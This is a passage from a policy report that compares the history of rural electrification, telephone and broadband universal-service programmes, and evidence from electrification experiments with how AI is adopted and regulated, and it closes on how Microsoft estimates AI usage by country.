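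Electricity reached farms much sooner in some states than in others. At the end of 1934, almost half the farms in Washington state and 41 percent of those in Massachusetts had central-station service, compared with 1.7 percent in Louisiana and 1.2 percent in Arkansas. Over the next five and a half years, the share rose from 21 to 70 percent in Michigan, but only to 5.8 percent in Arkansas.

### How much credit the government deserves

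The historian Richard Hirsh finds in *Powering American Farms* (2022) that private companies roughly quadrupled the number of farms with electricity between 1923 and 1933. His account disputes the usual story that greedy utilities ignored farmers until the government stepped in. He gives much of the credit to agricultural engineers at the land-grant colleges, the state universities that Congress endowed to teach farming and engineering. With money from the utilities, these engineers developed uses of electricity that were profitable for both farmers and utilities. The New Deal agencies then built on what the engineers had learned. Hirsh also finds that private companies connected more farms than the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) did until 1950.

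The REA's own numbers partly support him. The number of farms with service rose by about 1.13 million between the end of 1934 and June 1940. Eight months later, in February 1941, REA-financed systems had 691,000 customers. Even if every one of those was a newly connected farm, other suppliers must have connected at least 437,000.

It is harder to say what those companies would have done without the REA. The agency claimed that its programme pushed them into areas they had neglected, and it describes "spite lines" that utilities put up almost overnight to take the best part of a new cooperative's territory. Such competition would explain much of the private building after 1935, but not the growth of the 1920s, which came before the REA existed. Even after the small number of farms with power had quadrupled, about nine in ten still had none, and the state figures suggest that the companies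 had gone where farms were close together and farmers had money. Hirsh's account and the older one are compatible, since the utilities were extending power to some farms while most farms in Arkansas still had none.

### Safety rules for thinly settled country

The Bureau of Standards began studying electrical hazards in 1913 and published the National Electrical Safety Code for trial in November 1916. Fire insurers already maintained an older code that dealt with fire. State commissions, cities and power companies adopted the new code piecemeal, often only as a reference. The Bureau's *Scope and Application of the National Electrical Safety Code* (1918) lists the national organizations that helped draft it. They include railways, telephone and telegraph companies, manufacturers, insurers and the electrical workers' union, but no farmers' group.

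Farm districts nevertheless got lighter requirements. The required strength of a line depended on its voltage, what it crossed, the local ice and wind, and how many people a falling wire might reach. In its 1928 discussion, the Bureau of Standards compared a district of 1,000 people per square mile with one of 10, and reasoned that the denser district needed stronger lines and had enough business to pay for them. Grades A, B and C each had definite strength requirements, but a country line that crossed no railway and endangered no telephone wire could fall into grade N, which had few requirements beyond a minimum wire size.

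Some rules were negotiable, but every line had to meet those on clearance, such as how high a wire must hang above a road. The Bureau wanted those heights to be nearly the same across the country. If one district hung its wires much higher than its neighbours did, people there would start using taller hay derricks and furniture vans, and sooner or later somebody would drive one under a low wire in a neighbouring district.

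Grading by the number of people exposed prevents the most harm for the money, but it does not protect each person equally. A farmer who works every day beside a weak pole is in more danger than a shopper who walks past a strong one, even if the farmer is the only person for a mile around. The Bureau defended this approach partly on practical grounds, because it preferred moderate rules that companies would generally follow to ideal ones that inspectors could not enforce.

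Some towns had capped the voltage of overhead lines, but the Bureau left such caps out of the code because they could slow the spread of electricity and keep more dangerous kinds of light and power in use. A low national cap would have ruled out the 6,900-volt farm line, and the kerosene lamps that farms used without it were dangerous. A retired South Carolina teacher told the REA about a school fire in the 1920s that started when a child knocked over a kerosene lamp and killed many people. A farm kept off the line would have been in the same position as the small hospital that gives up its tool.

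### What to do about old wiring

By 1916, thousands of miles of line and many wired buildings already did not meet the new code. In 1918 the Bureau of Standards told inspectors to apply the code to them only where the hazard was pronounced. Inspectors were to weigh the danger a change would remove against its cost and settle the matter in discussion with the owner, an approach the Bureau called reasonableness. Rebuilding an old line costs far more than the small added expense of building a new one safely.

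Illinois and Washington state had set deadlines for bringing old lines up to standard. The Bureau thought this was a serious mistake because owners facing the deadline would fight the whole code, and the drafters would then weaken the rules for new lines until old ones could pass. New lines could end up less safe than if the strict rules had applied only to them. The 1928 discussion took the same view and suggested doing the expensive work when a company was extending or rebuilding a line anyway. In the meantime, guards and warning signs were cheap and usually effective.

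Fixing one fault could also create another. Moving a wire that ran too close to a building might crowd the pole so badly that a lineman could no longer climb it safely. An inspector who knew only the clearance rule would miss the new hazard.

This relied heavily on the inspector's judgment and the company's goodwill. The Bureau told inspection departments to assume that utilities wanted to be as safe as was practicable, which was generous. A company that wanted to put off a costly repair needed only to argue that the cost was disproportionate.

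### Who checked the lines

The 1918 circular estimates that in most places, checking every existing installation yearly would take several times as many inspectors as there were. State agencies had far fewer inspectors than the cities and the fire insurers, and state inspectors had many other things to inspect besides wiring. Pennsylvania therefore arranged for the insurers' inspectors, who already visited factories to look for fire risks, to check for dangers to life on the same visit. California was considering something similar. In the 1928 discussion, lines were not expected to get routine official inspections. The company had to inspect its own lines, preferably using people who had not built them.

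This arrangement relied on the Bureau's 1918 reasoning that the strength rules mostly affected heavy lines, and that a company large enough to build one would have a competent man to plan it. A cooperative of ranchers drawing a route on a county map at the kitchen table had no such person, so under the Bureau's system it would have had a capacity duty that nobody could fulfil.

The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) sent field engineers to cooperatives, offered standard designs that a small borrower could not have paid for alone, and had to approve the technical qualifications of each cooperative's manager. As a condition of its loans, it required contractors to follow the safety code and any stricter state or local rules. Hardly any engineers knew rural conditions, so the REA hired them straight from college and trained them by rotating them through its divisions for ten weeks at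 a time. The design work that made farm lines cheap also made them easier to build to code, since a cooperative that used the standard assemblies did not have to work out the strength of each pole. By the time the National Bureau of Standards' *Discussion of the National Electrical Safety Code* (1944) appeared, the REA had a seat on the committee that wrote it, and the code had a separate part on electric fences.

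But the REA was also the lender, and it had promised Congress cheap lines. Its model law exempted cooperatives from regulation by state commissions, on the theory that customers who own a company will regulate it themselves. In several states, those commissions applied the safety code to power lines. Where the exemption covered safety as well as rates, the REA may have been the only outside check on a cooperative's lines, and it wanted them built quickly and cheaply.

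Farmhouse wiring was probably harder to police than the power lines. Inspectors who knew indoor wiring worked mostly for cities and fire insurers, and a farm outside the city limits had no municipal inspector to call. The REA tied its wiring loans to "safe, adequate wiring", which gave the cooperative some say over the work, but the loan terms did not cover a farmer who paid an electrician in cash or did the job himself.

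The record of deaths and injuries is thin. The 1918 circular describes a hundred accidents from 1913, including one that killed a farmer when a live wire beside his land broke and fell on him. The Bureau of Standards took these cases from newspapers as typical examples and warned that they did not indicate how many people electricity killed or injured in a year. The accidents also happened before the code and long before the REA. The Iowa sleet storm shows that light lines could stay up in bad weather, but not how often linemen and farm families got hurt. Without accident rates for farm and town lines, and some count of how much farm wiring was inspected, it is impossible to tell whether the lighter rural rules caused more deaths than they prevented by replacing lamps sooner.

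## The historical record: universal service in telephone and broadband

American farms got telephones well before they got electricity. In 1920, 38.7 percent of farms had a telephone, and ten years later only about one in ten had electricity. Universal service is the policy of making a network available to everyone at an affordable price, usually by subsidy. The policy may have come too late to explain those telephones, and the phrase originally meant something else.

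### What Vail meant by universal service

Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, first used the phrase "universal service" in the company's annual report for 1907. AT&T owned the Bell System, the telephone business that grew out of Alexander Graham Bell's patents. Two years later he was describing the system's aims as "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". Mueller (1994) argues in *Universal Service in Telephone History* that Vail wanted one interconnected network under one management, not a telephone in every home. The network would be like Western Union's telegraph, which linked the main business centres but never reached households or farms.

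Bell's record fits that reading. In 1895, after 18 years of Bell monopoly, the country had 252,000 telephones, about one for every 276 people, and businesses had nine in ten of them. Rural areas had 62 percent of the population but 3 percent of the telephones. A Bell customer in Quincy, Illinois, could call Chicago but not the rest of the county. Cost does not explain the neglect of rural areas, because small switchboards were cheap and hand-operated exchanges became less efficient as they grew.

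### A race between networks that would not connect

Bell's basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and independent companies moved into the towns that Bell had ignored. By 1907 they had opened 10,109 exchanges, ten times as many as Bell had opened during its monopoly, and farmers' groups had set up another 17,702 small systems. Bell and the independents mostly refused to carry each other's calls. By 1902 more than half the people in towns of over 5,000 lived where two unconnected exchanges competed, and large businesses often subscribed to both.

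Mueller thinks this refusal to connect networks drove the spread of telephones into the countryside. Suppose two companies in a county have 1,000 customers each, and one of them signs up 100 farmers. If the networks are separate, only its customers can call the farmers, so a shopkeeper on the rival network who sells to farmers has a reason to switch. If the networks are connected, everyone can call the farmers, and the company that paid for the line gains no advantage. Separate networks therefore made it worth building lines that lost money on their own. In 1909 a Southwestern Bell representative admitted that the company had spent ten years building lines "that we ought not to have constructed" except to outdo a rival. Average local rates fell by more than half between 1894 and 1900, and companies put as many as ten households on one line.

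By 1920, 30 percent of American households had a telephone. Farm households were more likely than average to have one, and in Iowa 86 percent of farms did. Most of Europe had no independent telephone companies, and in 1912 Europe had 0.7 telephones for every 100 people, compared with 8.8 in the United States.

Most of the early growth in rural telephone service came before regulated monopoly, which is strong evidence against crediting monopoly with it. There is weaker evidence that the growth was caused by competing networks refusing to connect with each other. The independents were strongest in states such as Iowa, Illinois and Indiana, where farms were prosperous and farmers also adopted hybrid corn early. Those farmers might have bought telephones even if the networks had been connected. Six in ten American farms still had no telephone in 1920.

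### From the 1934 Act to "reasonably comparable"

In the Communications Act of 1934, Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and told it to make reliable service available, as far as possible, to all Americans at reasonable charges. The Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) treats that instruction as the beginning of universal service. Mueller considers the instruction boilerplate. The Act never uses the phrase "universal service", and its sponsor in the House, Sam Rayburn, told Congress that the Act left existing telephone law as it was.

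Regulators eventually let companies charge more than cost for long-distance calls and use the surplus to keep local service cheap, so that a New York brokerage firm helped pay for home telephones in the small town of Fishkill. According to Mueller, this system was first used deliberately to subsidise households around 1970, when about 85 percent already had a telephone. He credits rising incomes for most of the growth in telephone ownership. It remains unclear how many of the other 15 percent, the people the policy was meant to help, would have got a telephone without it.

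A hidden subsidy of this kind needs a monopoly, because a rival can undercut the inflated price. In 1996 Congress opened the industry to competition and replaced the hidden subsidies with an explicit fund. Section 254 of the amended Act sets out the principle that people in rural and other high-cost areas should have services "reasonably comparable" to those in cities, at reasonably comparable rates. Because this standard is relative to cities, a rural line that was good enough may stop being so when city service improves, although "reasonably" lets the FCC tolerate some gap.

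Section 254 also limits what the fund can pay for. As the Supreme Court reads it, a service must be essential to education, public health or safety, and a substantial majority of residential customers must already subscribe to it. This keeps telephone customers from paying for novelties, but households that cannot afford a new service must wait for help until most others have bought it.

### How the fund raises and spends its money

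Every company that carries calls between states pays into the Universal Service Fund. Each quarter the FCC sets the rate, which it calls the contribution factor:

contribution factor = the fund's projected costs / carriers' projected interstate and international revenue

The rate for October to December 2026 is 42.0 percent, according to *Announcements* (2026) from USAC, the nonprofit company that runs the fund for the FCC. It was 38.8 percent in the previous quarter and 25.2 percent at the start of 2022.

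Carriers usually pass the charge on to customers, and the FCC caps what they may add. At the current rate, a customer with $10 of interstate charges on a bill can pay up to $4.20 more. The FCC also reduces each carrier's revenue before applying the rate, so that the fee isn't charged on money collected to pay it. USAC's *Contribution Factors* lists that reduction as 27.8 percent for the third quarter of 2026. A carrier with $1 million of revenue therefore owed 38.8 percent of about $722,000, or about $280,000.

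The Universal Service Fund spends roughly $8 billion a year on networks in rural and other high-cost areas, discounts for low-income households, schools and libraries, and rural health care. Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at 37.6% in 2026* (2025) notes that the fund still charges voice revenue but now mainly supports broadband. A household with a telephone but no internet subscription therefore helps pay for networks it does not use. When voice revenue falls and costs do not, the contribution rate has to rise, which gives customers another reason to drop the services that carry the charge.

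The advocacy group Consumers' Research argued that the charge was a tax, and that Congress could not let an agency set it without a numerical limit. A federal appeals court struck the system down, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in June 2025. Justice Kagan reasoned that Congress had told the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount, meaning enough for the programmes and no more, and had specified which recipients and services they could support. She added that Congress could set a numerical cap so high that it limited nothing. The Court also accepted USAC's role, because USAC only proposes figures that the FCC can change.

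### BEAD, five years on

Congress made a much larger single payment in November 2021, when it created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme with $42.45 billion. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, passes the money to states, which choose companies to build the networks. Free State Foundation's *Revised BEAD Program Connects its First Location* (2026) dates the first connection to 14 May 2026, 1,641 days after the law was signed. If a 2021 rule had included an online step and given unconnected areas two years to catch up, the grace period would have ended two and a half years before BEAD connected anyone.

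Part of the delay came from a restart in June 2025, when NTIA withdrew its earlier guidance and conditional approvals and gave states 90 days to meet new requirements (Pew, 2026). By late August 2026, NTIA had approved all 56 state and territorial plans. According to Broadband Breakfast's *With all BEAD Plans Approved* (2026), the plans would cost $18.19 billion and reach 3.79 million locations, about $4,800 each. Fibre would serve 63 percent of these locations, satellite 22 percent, fixed wireless 13 percent and cable 2 percent.

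The states' draft plans allotted about $1 billion to the two satellite companies, SpaceX and Amazon, or very roughly $1,200 a location. The other locations average closer to $5,800. The saving is large, but it raises the question behind section 254 of whether satellite service on a farm is reasonably comparable to fibre in a city.

About $22.5 billion in BEAD funds remains. States had planned to use some of it to help people get online and to train workers, much as REA loans had paid for house wiring as well as power lines, but NTIA rescinded its approval of these uses in June 2025. In September 2026, NTIA made some of the money available for locations that earlier rounds had missed (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). At the end of that month, six senators were still asking for guidance on other uses (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*,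 2026).

That guidance is also supposed to name the states that will lose access to the leftover money because the Trump administration considers their AI laws too restrictive. A state that passes a strict AI safety law could therefore lose funds that might have helped its residents get online and use AI at all.

### The costs and benefits that the accounts leave out

Arguments about such programmes usually compare what the system spends with what each newly connected person gains. In the book *Universal Access and Its Asymmetries*, Harmeet Sawhney and Hamid Ekbia object that this leaves out what individuals pay to be connected and what the system gains by connecting them. The Benton Institute's notice about the book, also titled *Universal Access and Its Asymmetries*, places broadband in a line of such projects that includes the post, the telephone, education and electricity.

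Rural mail delivery, one of the book's cases, illustrates this well. Until 1896, American farmers fetched their mail from the nearest post office, often a counter in a village store. The Post Office then began delivering to farms. On the usual account, the government paid for carriers and horses, and farmers saved a trip to the village.

But farmers also had to buy and put up their own mailboxes, and the Post Office would not start a route where the roads were bad. Local governments spent an estimated $72 million on bridges, culverts and other improvements between 1897 and 1908 to qualify for routes. Delivery routes also replaced many village post offices, whose number peaked at about 77,000 in 1901. A family on a road too bad for a carrier could end up farther from its mail than before, and village storekeepers lost the customers who used to come in for their letters.

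Newspapers, advertisers and mail-order companies, in turn, gained regular access to millions of rural customers. That strengthens the case for making the system pay for its own extension, which was partly an investment in its growth. This access also means that people who never asked for the new service can lose by it. The Southwestern Bell representative who admitted building unprofitable lines was describing the same kind of gain to the system.

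### Taking away the copper telephone line

As universal networks replace older ones, some people are still using the old network when its owner wants to close it. Most Americans have moved from copper telephone lines to mobile and internet services, but a copper network costs nearly as much to maintain with few users as with many, so the cost per line rises. The FCC's *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) cites one provider that reports spending about $6 billion a year on copper for a shrinking number of customers.

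In March 2026 the FCC voted unanimously to make it easier for carriers to close copper networks. It ended its public notices of copper retirements and the process by which connected companies could object, though carriers must still announce their plans, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted R&O Modernizing Networks and Services* (2026). It also extended automatic approval after 31 days to every application to discontinue a service, while keeping safeguards for emergency calls, as ISE Magazine's *FCC Adopts Rules to Accelerate Shift From Copper to Next-Gen Networks* reports. Carriers may now stop offering copper services to new customers without the FCC's approval, though existing customers can keep their lines for now.

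The FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026), the formal notice of the rules, sets a general effective date of 20 May 2026 but delays several sections indefinitely, including one on the procedure for discontinuing a service.

What happens to the remaining customers depends mostly on what regulators accept as a replacement. California's carrier-of-last-resort rules oblige a telephone company to serve anyone in its territory who asks. AT&T wants to end copper service at more than 184,000 locations there. The FCC approved the plan, but the state did not, because it is less willing to count wireless coverage as a substitute for a landline. On 20 November 2026 the FCC overrode the state's rules (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Preempts California Copper Retirement Rules*). Ten days later the state was taking the agency to court (Neenan, 2026, *California Sues FCC Over Copper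 Preemption Order*).

A traditional copper line draws its power from the exchange, so it can work through a blackout, while a mobile phone needs a charged battery and a signal inside the house. But Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, supports the March rules by arguing that old copper is a poor safeguard when thieves have stolen it or a storm has brought it down. She also warned, in remarks quoted in Telecompetitor's *FCC reaches deregulation compromise to hasten IP transition*, that the people most affected are often in rural, remote, tribal and low-income communities, where the alternatives are least developed.

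Some customers keep their copper lines out of habit, and others because nothing else works where they live. A rule based only on coverage in the area treats both groups the same. Testing the replacement service at each address would distinguish them, and it would cost little compared with $6 billion a year if only a small share of addresses were in doubt.

### Where the comparison with AI holds, and where it fails

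The comparison holds best for people who are losing the old way of doing things. An office that moves most of its claims to an AI system has the same reason to close its counter as AT&T has to close an exchange, because the cost of serving each remaining person keeps rising. Whether those people lose out depends, as in California, on who decides that the new system works for them and on what evidence. Online AI tools are also unavailable on a farm until somebody connects it to the internet.

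Farm power lines were rarely profitable where customers were far apart. *Commonalities* (Malone, 2001), which compares rural electrification with rural internet access, reports that in 1998 investor-owned American electric utilities had 33 customers and $60,921 of revenue per mile of line, while rural cooperatives had 6 customers and $7,873. An AI company, by contrast, sends its service over networks that others have built, so a clinic 50 miles from its nearest neighbour costs it about as much to serve as one in a city.

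AI costs the most to provide to customers whose language, records or patients differ from those the developer designed for, because someone has to adapt and test the tool for them. Some of these customers are in cities, so a subsidy that followed section 254 in targeting rural and high-cost areas would miss them.

Regulators could also impose a duty to serve on the telephone company because it owned the only wire to the house. No AI developer has an exclusive territory like that. A clinic can often switch to another developer or run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. One company's withdrawal may therefore do less damage, but regulators also have no obvious company to require to stay. Late adopters cannot count on a repeat of the race that Mueller describes, because network effects are weaker for AI than for the telephone.

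Telephone customers also know at once when the line is dead, whereas a clinic may never learn that its AI tool makes more mistakes on local patients. Proposals to subsidise AI on the telephone model would therefore have to pay for local testing as well as access. Otherwise, late adopters could get a service that appears comparable but is more dangerous.

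## Experiments and natural experiments: what connecting late regions achieved

Counting newly connected farms or homes does not show whether electricity made anyone better off. Comparing places with and without power can mislead, because the better-off tend to get connected first. In western Kenya, households that already had grid power owned more land and livestock than their neighbours and lived in better-built houses, but some of that wealth probably came before the electricity. To separate the effect of electricity from existing wealth, economists offer connections at random or look for a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to a place's prospects determined when it got connected.

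### American farm counties

In *Flip the Switch*, Kitchens and Fishback (2013) studied 1,377 counties with fewer than 20,000 people, some of which received REA loans between 1935 and 1939. They tested whether counties that borrowed more per farm improved more over the 1930s. The REA preferred projects near existing power lines, so they adjusted for the distance to the nearest line and power station, as well as for each county's starting conditions and other New Deal spending.

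The 1930s were so bad for farmers that the loans mostly reduced their losses. In the counties that borrowed, the value of farm output fell by about 12 percent between 1929 and 1939. Kitchens and Fishback estimate that it would have fallen by about 15 percent without the average loan of $77 per farm (in 1967 prices). Land and buildings lost 16 percent of their value per acre instead of 20 percent. The loans also account for about an eighth of the fall in infant deaths in those counties. They had small effects on shops and factories and no clear effect on population.

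As a check, Kitchens and Fishback ran the same analysis on the 1920s, before the REA existed. Counties that would later borrow more had not been growing any faster, at least on the measures with data for both decades, so it is unlikely that the REA simply lent to counties that were already doing better. But distance from the grid explains only about 3 percent of the differences in lending, and a county whose farmers were organized enough to form a cooperative may also have been better at surviving the Depression.

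Lewis and Severnini (2017), in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, instead used the location of power plants to estimate the effects of electrification. Companies opened more than 600 large plants between 1930 and 1960, choosing sites with cheap fuel, cooling water and access to city customers. Rural customers used less than a tenth of the output. A farm county near a new plant therefore tended to get power sooner for reasons that had little to do with its own prospects.

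Across 2,162 rural counties, better access to electricity raised farm employment, farmland values and house prices in the short run, while local incomes and total population barely moved. Lewis and Severnini use the higher property prices to estimate that a typical farm household would have given up 24 percent of its yearly income for electricity, enough to justify a line with fewer than four farms to the mile. About 60 percent of the benefit came from a better home, with electric light, pumped water and washing machines, so a study that looked only at incomes would have missed most of the gain.

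However, the 24 percent figure is a large extrapolation. Being ten miles nearer to a plant raised farmland values by 0.45 percent and the share of farms with electricity by about a third of a percentage point. Lewis and Severnini divide the first number by the second to estimate the effect of going from no farms with electricity in a county to all of them. If being near a plant also raised land values even slightly for other reasons, the estimate would be much too high.

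Their long-run comparison is between counties that gained most of their access to electricity in the 1930s and counties that gained it in the next two decades. In 2000, about 40 years after nearly every farm had power, the early counties still had 15 percent more people and 18 percent more jobs. Early counties near cities turned into suburbs and lost farmland, while farming stayed more productive in remote ones. Some of those people and businesses would otherwise have settled in the late counties, so the gain to the country as a whole was smaller than 15 percent.

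### Kenya: what households would pay, and what they gained

By 2013 the Kenyan government had run power lines to most rural schools, clinics and market centres. *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2019) studied 150 communities where 94.5 percent of households within 600 metres of a transformer still had no connection. The standard price of a connection was $398, and most rural households had annual incomes below $1,000 per person.

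In 2014 the researchers worked with Kenya's Rural Electrification Authority to offer a discount to 1,139 households in 75 randomly chosen communities. The households had eight weeks to pay, and the offer included free basic wiring with one bulb socket and two power outlets. Another 1,150 households in the other 75 communities faced the usual price.

| Price of a connection | Share of households that took it |
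|---|---|
| $398 | 1.3% |
| $284 | 7.1% |
| $171 | 23.7% |
| Free | Nearly all |

The government later chose $171 as the price for its own national programme, expecting far more people to pay it. Among households that bought a discounted connection, 29 percent had gone without basic goods to afford it and 19 percent had left school fees unpaid.

Connecting a community had a fixed cost of roughly $2,450, plus close to $1,000 per home, which fell a little as more homes joined. The average cost per home was $1,226, and Lee and colleagues estimate that it would fall to $739 if every household in a community signed up. Based on how many households accepted at each price, they calculate that households valued a connection at only $147 on average, about a fifth of even the $739 cost.

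Surveyors returned about 16 and 32 months after the connections. The most useful comparison is between households offered a free connection and those offered no discount, because almost every household offered a free connection took it. The connected households spent about $2 a month on electricity and bought few appliances. Lee and colleagues found no detectable change in their assets, consumption or health, or in their children's test scores. The combined effect on economic outcomes was 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, so a large gain is very unlikely. People did report more hours of work and somewhat more satisfaction with life, though some may have said what they thought the surveyors wanted to hear.

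Poor service might explain the disappointing results. Households waited 188 days on average for the power to come on. In the following months, 29 of the 150 transformers had at least one long blackout, and these blackouts lasted four months on average. Contractors also put up 21 percent fewer poles than budgeted. Lee and colleagues calculated what would happen if they removed the blackouts, delays and missing materials one at a time, and in each case the programme still cost more than it was worth. Its benefits exceeded its costs, by $83 per household, only in a calculation that removed all three problems, made credit easier to get and assumed 30 years of rising incomes.

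### India: the same programme in small and large villages

India's national electrification programme, which began in 2005, covered more than 400,000 villages. In its first wave, a village qualified only if it had a neighbourhood of more than 300 people. Burlig and Preonas (2024), in *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?*, used this cutoff to compare villages just above it with villages just below, which should otherwise have been similar. To study larger villages, they also compared the districts that received money first with those that received it later.

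The programme brought more electricity. Villages just above the cutoff were 4.3 percentage points more likely to have power for shops and businesses, and the share of households using electricity rose by 5.6 percentage points in the districts funded first. But people's spending had hardly changed three to five years later. The village comparison rules out an average gain of more than 2 percent, and the district comparison rules out a gain of more than 8 percent.

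Those averages include many households that the programme never connected, so Burlig and Preonas scaled up their results to estimate the return on connecting everyone, counting 20 years of benefits. Governments often want such projects to return at least 10 to 12 percent a year.

| Village population | Yearly return on full electrification |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 2,000 | 33% |

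In larger villages, more people shared the cost of the line and each of them gained more. There is also some evidence that businesses grew there, but not in the small villages. The estimate for larger villages is very imprecise, since the effect on monthly spending per person could be anywhere from a loss of about 380 rupees to a gain of about 2,160, against an average of 948. Burlig and Preonas ranked village sizes the same way when they valued the electricity households used, so the pattern is more believable than any single number in it.

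### Fast internet in African towns

Results for the internet look much better. Undersea cables reached different parts of the African coast at different times, and each brought fast internet to places already on the land-based cable network. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) uses the cable arrivals and maps of that network to compare places in 12 countries that could get the faster service with places that could not, before and after it came.

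Employment rose substantially, including among less-educated workers, although the gains were largest in higher-skill jobs. In the countries with data on companies, more new firms opened, and firms became more productive and exported more. Hjort and Poulsen found little or no sign that jobs had simply moved from places without the service. This suggests that the early places did not grow at the expense of late adopters, at least in the years covered, but evidence from American counties suggests that the disadvantage of adopting late can take decades to appear.

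Places on the cable network probably already had electricity, and firms with computers and staff who could use them. A farm household in western Kenya that got its first light bulb had few of those things. Hjort and Poulsen's results are therefore evidence about places that were ready for a faster connection, and much weaker evidence about the villages the network had not reached, which most resemble today's late adopters of AI.

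### Why the results differ

Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, who ran the Kenyan trial, later reviewed the conflicting evidence in *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?* They attribute the conflict to differences in methods, in what the programmes provided, in how far benefits could spread to neighbours, and in who received them. They add that effects can differ even between people in neighbouring villages.

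Scale explains much of the difference between the Kenyan and American results. The Kenyan trial offered cheaper connections to only about 15 households in each community, while the American studies measured whole counties. A mill or cold store that opens because of a new power line can serve a county but would have few customers in a hamlet. Comparing counties also includes businesses that start in the next village, which a survey of connected households would miss.

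Poverty also matters, though perhaps less than it seems. Kitchens and Fishback point out that many rural counties the REA served had incomes similar to those in developing countries today. But farmers there sold milk, eggs and crops, and used electricity to cool the milk and pump water for the fields. They could also borrow to wire their homes and buy appliances. Lewis and Severnini suggest that this credit helps explain why gains were larger in America than in poor countries.

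The Kenyan trial gives this idea partial support. When researchers asked households whether they would buy a connection at $171, 58 percent said yes. When they added a six-week payment deadline, only 27 percent did, close to the 24 percent who actually paid. Many people apparently wanted power but could not raise the cash in time. But families that paid nothing for their connection still gained little, so a loan for the connection alone would not have been enough. They also needed appliances. New customers used about 11 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with 190 for the average household in Nairobi.

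Unreliable power reduces the value of a connection. *Benefits of Electrification and the Role of Reliability*, which follows Indian households from 2005 to 2012, links a connection with reliable power to a 17 percent rise in income, and a connection alone to a 9.6 percent rise. These are associations, and places with steady power may also have had better roads or better-run local governments, while the households that got connected may already have had rising incomes. That could be why even the lower figure looks high compared with what Burlig and Preonas found. The comparison is also inexact because Burlig and Preonas averaged over everyone in the area, including people who stayed unconnected.

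Time is the most hopeful explanation, because it implies that Kenya and India only need to wait. Researchers measured the effects in Kenya and India after three to five years at most, whereas some of the American gains took decades to appear. But the evidence from Rwanda is discouraging. Masselus et al. (2024) followed 41 rural communities for up to ten years after the grid arrived. Almost half the households still had no connection, and those that did used little electricity and did not use more over time. American farmers had rising incomes and easy credit during their long wait, which probably helped them more than the passing of time did.

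Masselus and colleagues conclude that economic benefits can hardly justify such programmes, so the remaining arguments for them are about fairness. Whether those arguments are enough depends on what else the money could buy. A government that believes everyone has a right to electric light may still choose to pay for it, just as American telephone customers pay for lines to remote farms.

### What this implies for AI

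Connecting people to a technology changes little in the first few years if they lack its complements. A clinic that receives a free AI tool may hardly use it, as happened with the free electricity connections in Kenya that nearly everyone accepted. The comparison is not exact, because many AI tools run on phones that people already own, so some uses need fewer complements than a refrigerator or an electric pump does. A tool that reads X-rays needs more, including an X-ray machine and someone who can treat the patient.

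The Indian results suggest that subsidies for AI would achieve more in a district hospital than in a village health post, because the hospital has more patients to share the costs and more staff to act on what the tool finds. They also suggest that funding hospitals first would be unpopular, because it would leave the worst-served places until last. The American results give reason to worry about that order, since the counties connected late never fully caught up.

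The take-up figures are the most useful ones here for anyone drafting a safety rule. An official who assumed in 2013 that every household near a transformer in those Kenyan communities had electricity would have been wrong about 19 of every 20 households. A grace period would help only if people could use it to get connected, and in Rwanda ten years was too short for almost half of them. A subsidy that cut the price by more than half still left three quarters of the Kenyan households offered it without power.

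None of these researchers tested a safety rule, and their results do not show how much harm one would do. They measured what people gained from a connection while the old alternatives were still available. A Kenyan family without grid power could keep using its kerosene lamp. If the government had moved school enrolment or crop payments to a website, the same family could have lost a great deal by being offline, even though a connection had been worth little to it before.

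The studies also leave out most of what a safety regulator would want to know. Kitchens and Fishback counted infant deaths, but none of the studies compared electrical accidents in places with strict and lax wiring rules. In Kenya, Lee and colleagues counted the poles and warned that the missing ones could leave wires sagging, with a greater risk of injury to people living nearby, but they did not count injuries.

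## Usage data: where AI has spread and where it has not

AI use is harder to measure than electrification in Kenya, where officials could count the homes that a power line reached. People often use AI on a phone or laptop they already own, and nobody keeps a register of users. The published figures come from technology companies and surveys, and each source counts something different.

### How Microsoft estimates a country's users

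The broadest figures come from Microsoft, which can see when many Windows users visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Diffusion* how the company turns these records into a share of everyone aged 15 to 64:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer or tablet × mobile scaling factor

For the first term, Microsoft leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, since they may mostly use another device. It also has no data on people who refuse to share it. Where fewer people than average agree to share, Microsoft mixes the country's own figure with the global average. If a country's sharing rate is half the average, the global average makes up half of the estimate. This pulls the estimates for some European countries towards the global average.

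The second term is based on the number of devices per working-age person, scaled so that the country with the fewest gets 0.1, however few it has. Microsoft added this floor to avoid unrealistically low estimates, but it may overstate the number of users in the poorest countries.

Phone use is the biggest source of doubt, because Microsoft's data come mainly from computers and it assumes that AI use divides between phones and computers as ordinary web traffic does. Suppose 30 percent of Windows users in a country use AI, the device term is 0.2, and phones carry one and a half times as much web traffic as computers. Then 6 percent of working-age people use AI on computers and 9 percent use it on phones, for a total of about 14.5 percent after subtracting half a point for people who use both. If only half as many people use AI on phones as Microsoft assumes, the true figure is about 10 percent.

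Microsoft has little data on Russia and Iran and only partial data on China. In the 2025 paper, eight East African countries share one pooled figure, so the estimate for Uganda is an average that includes Somalia and Tanzania.

### The gap between North and South

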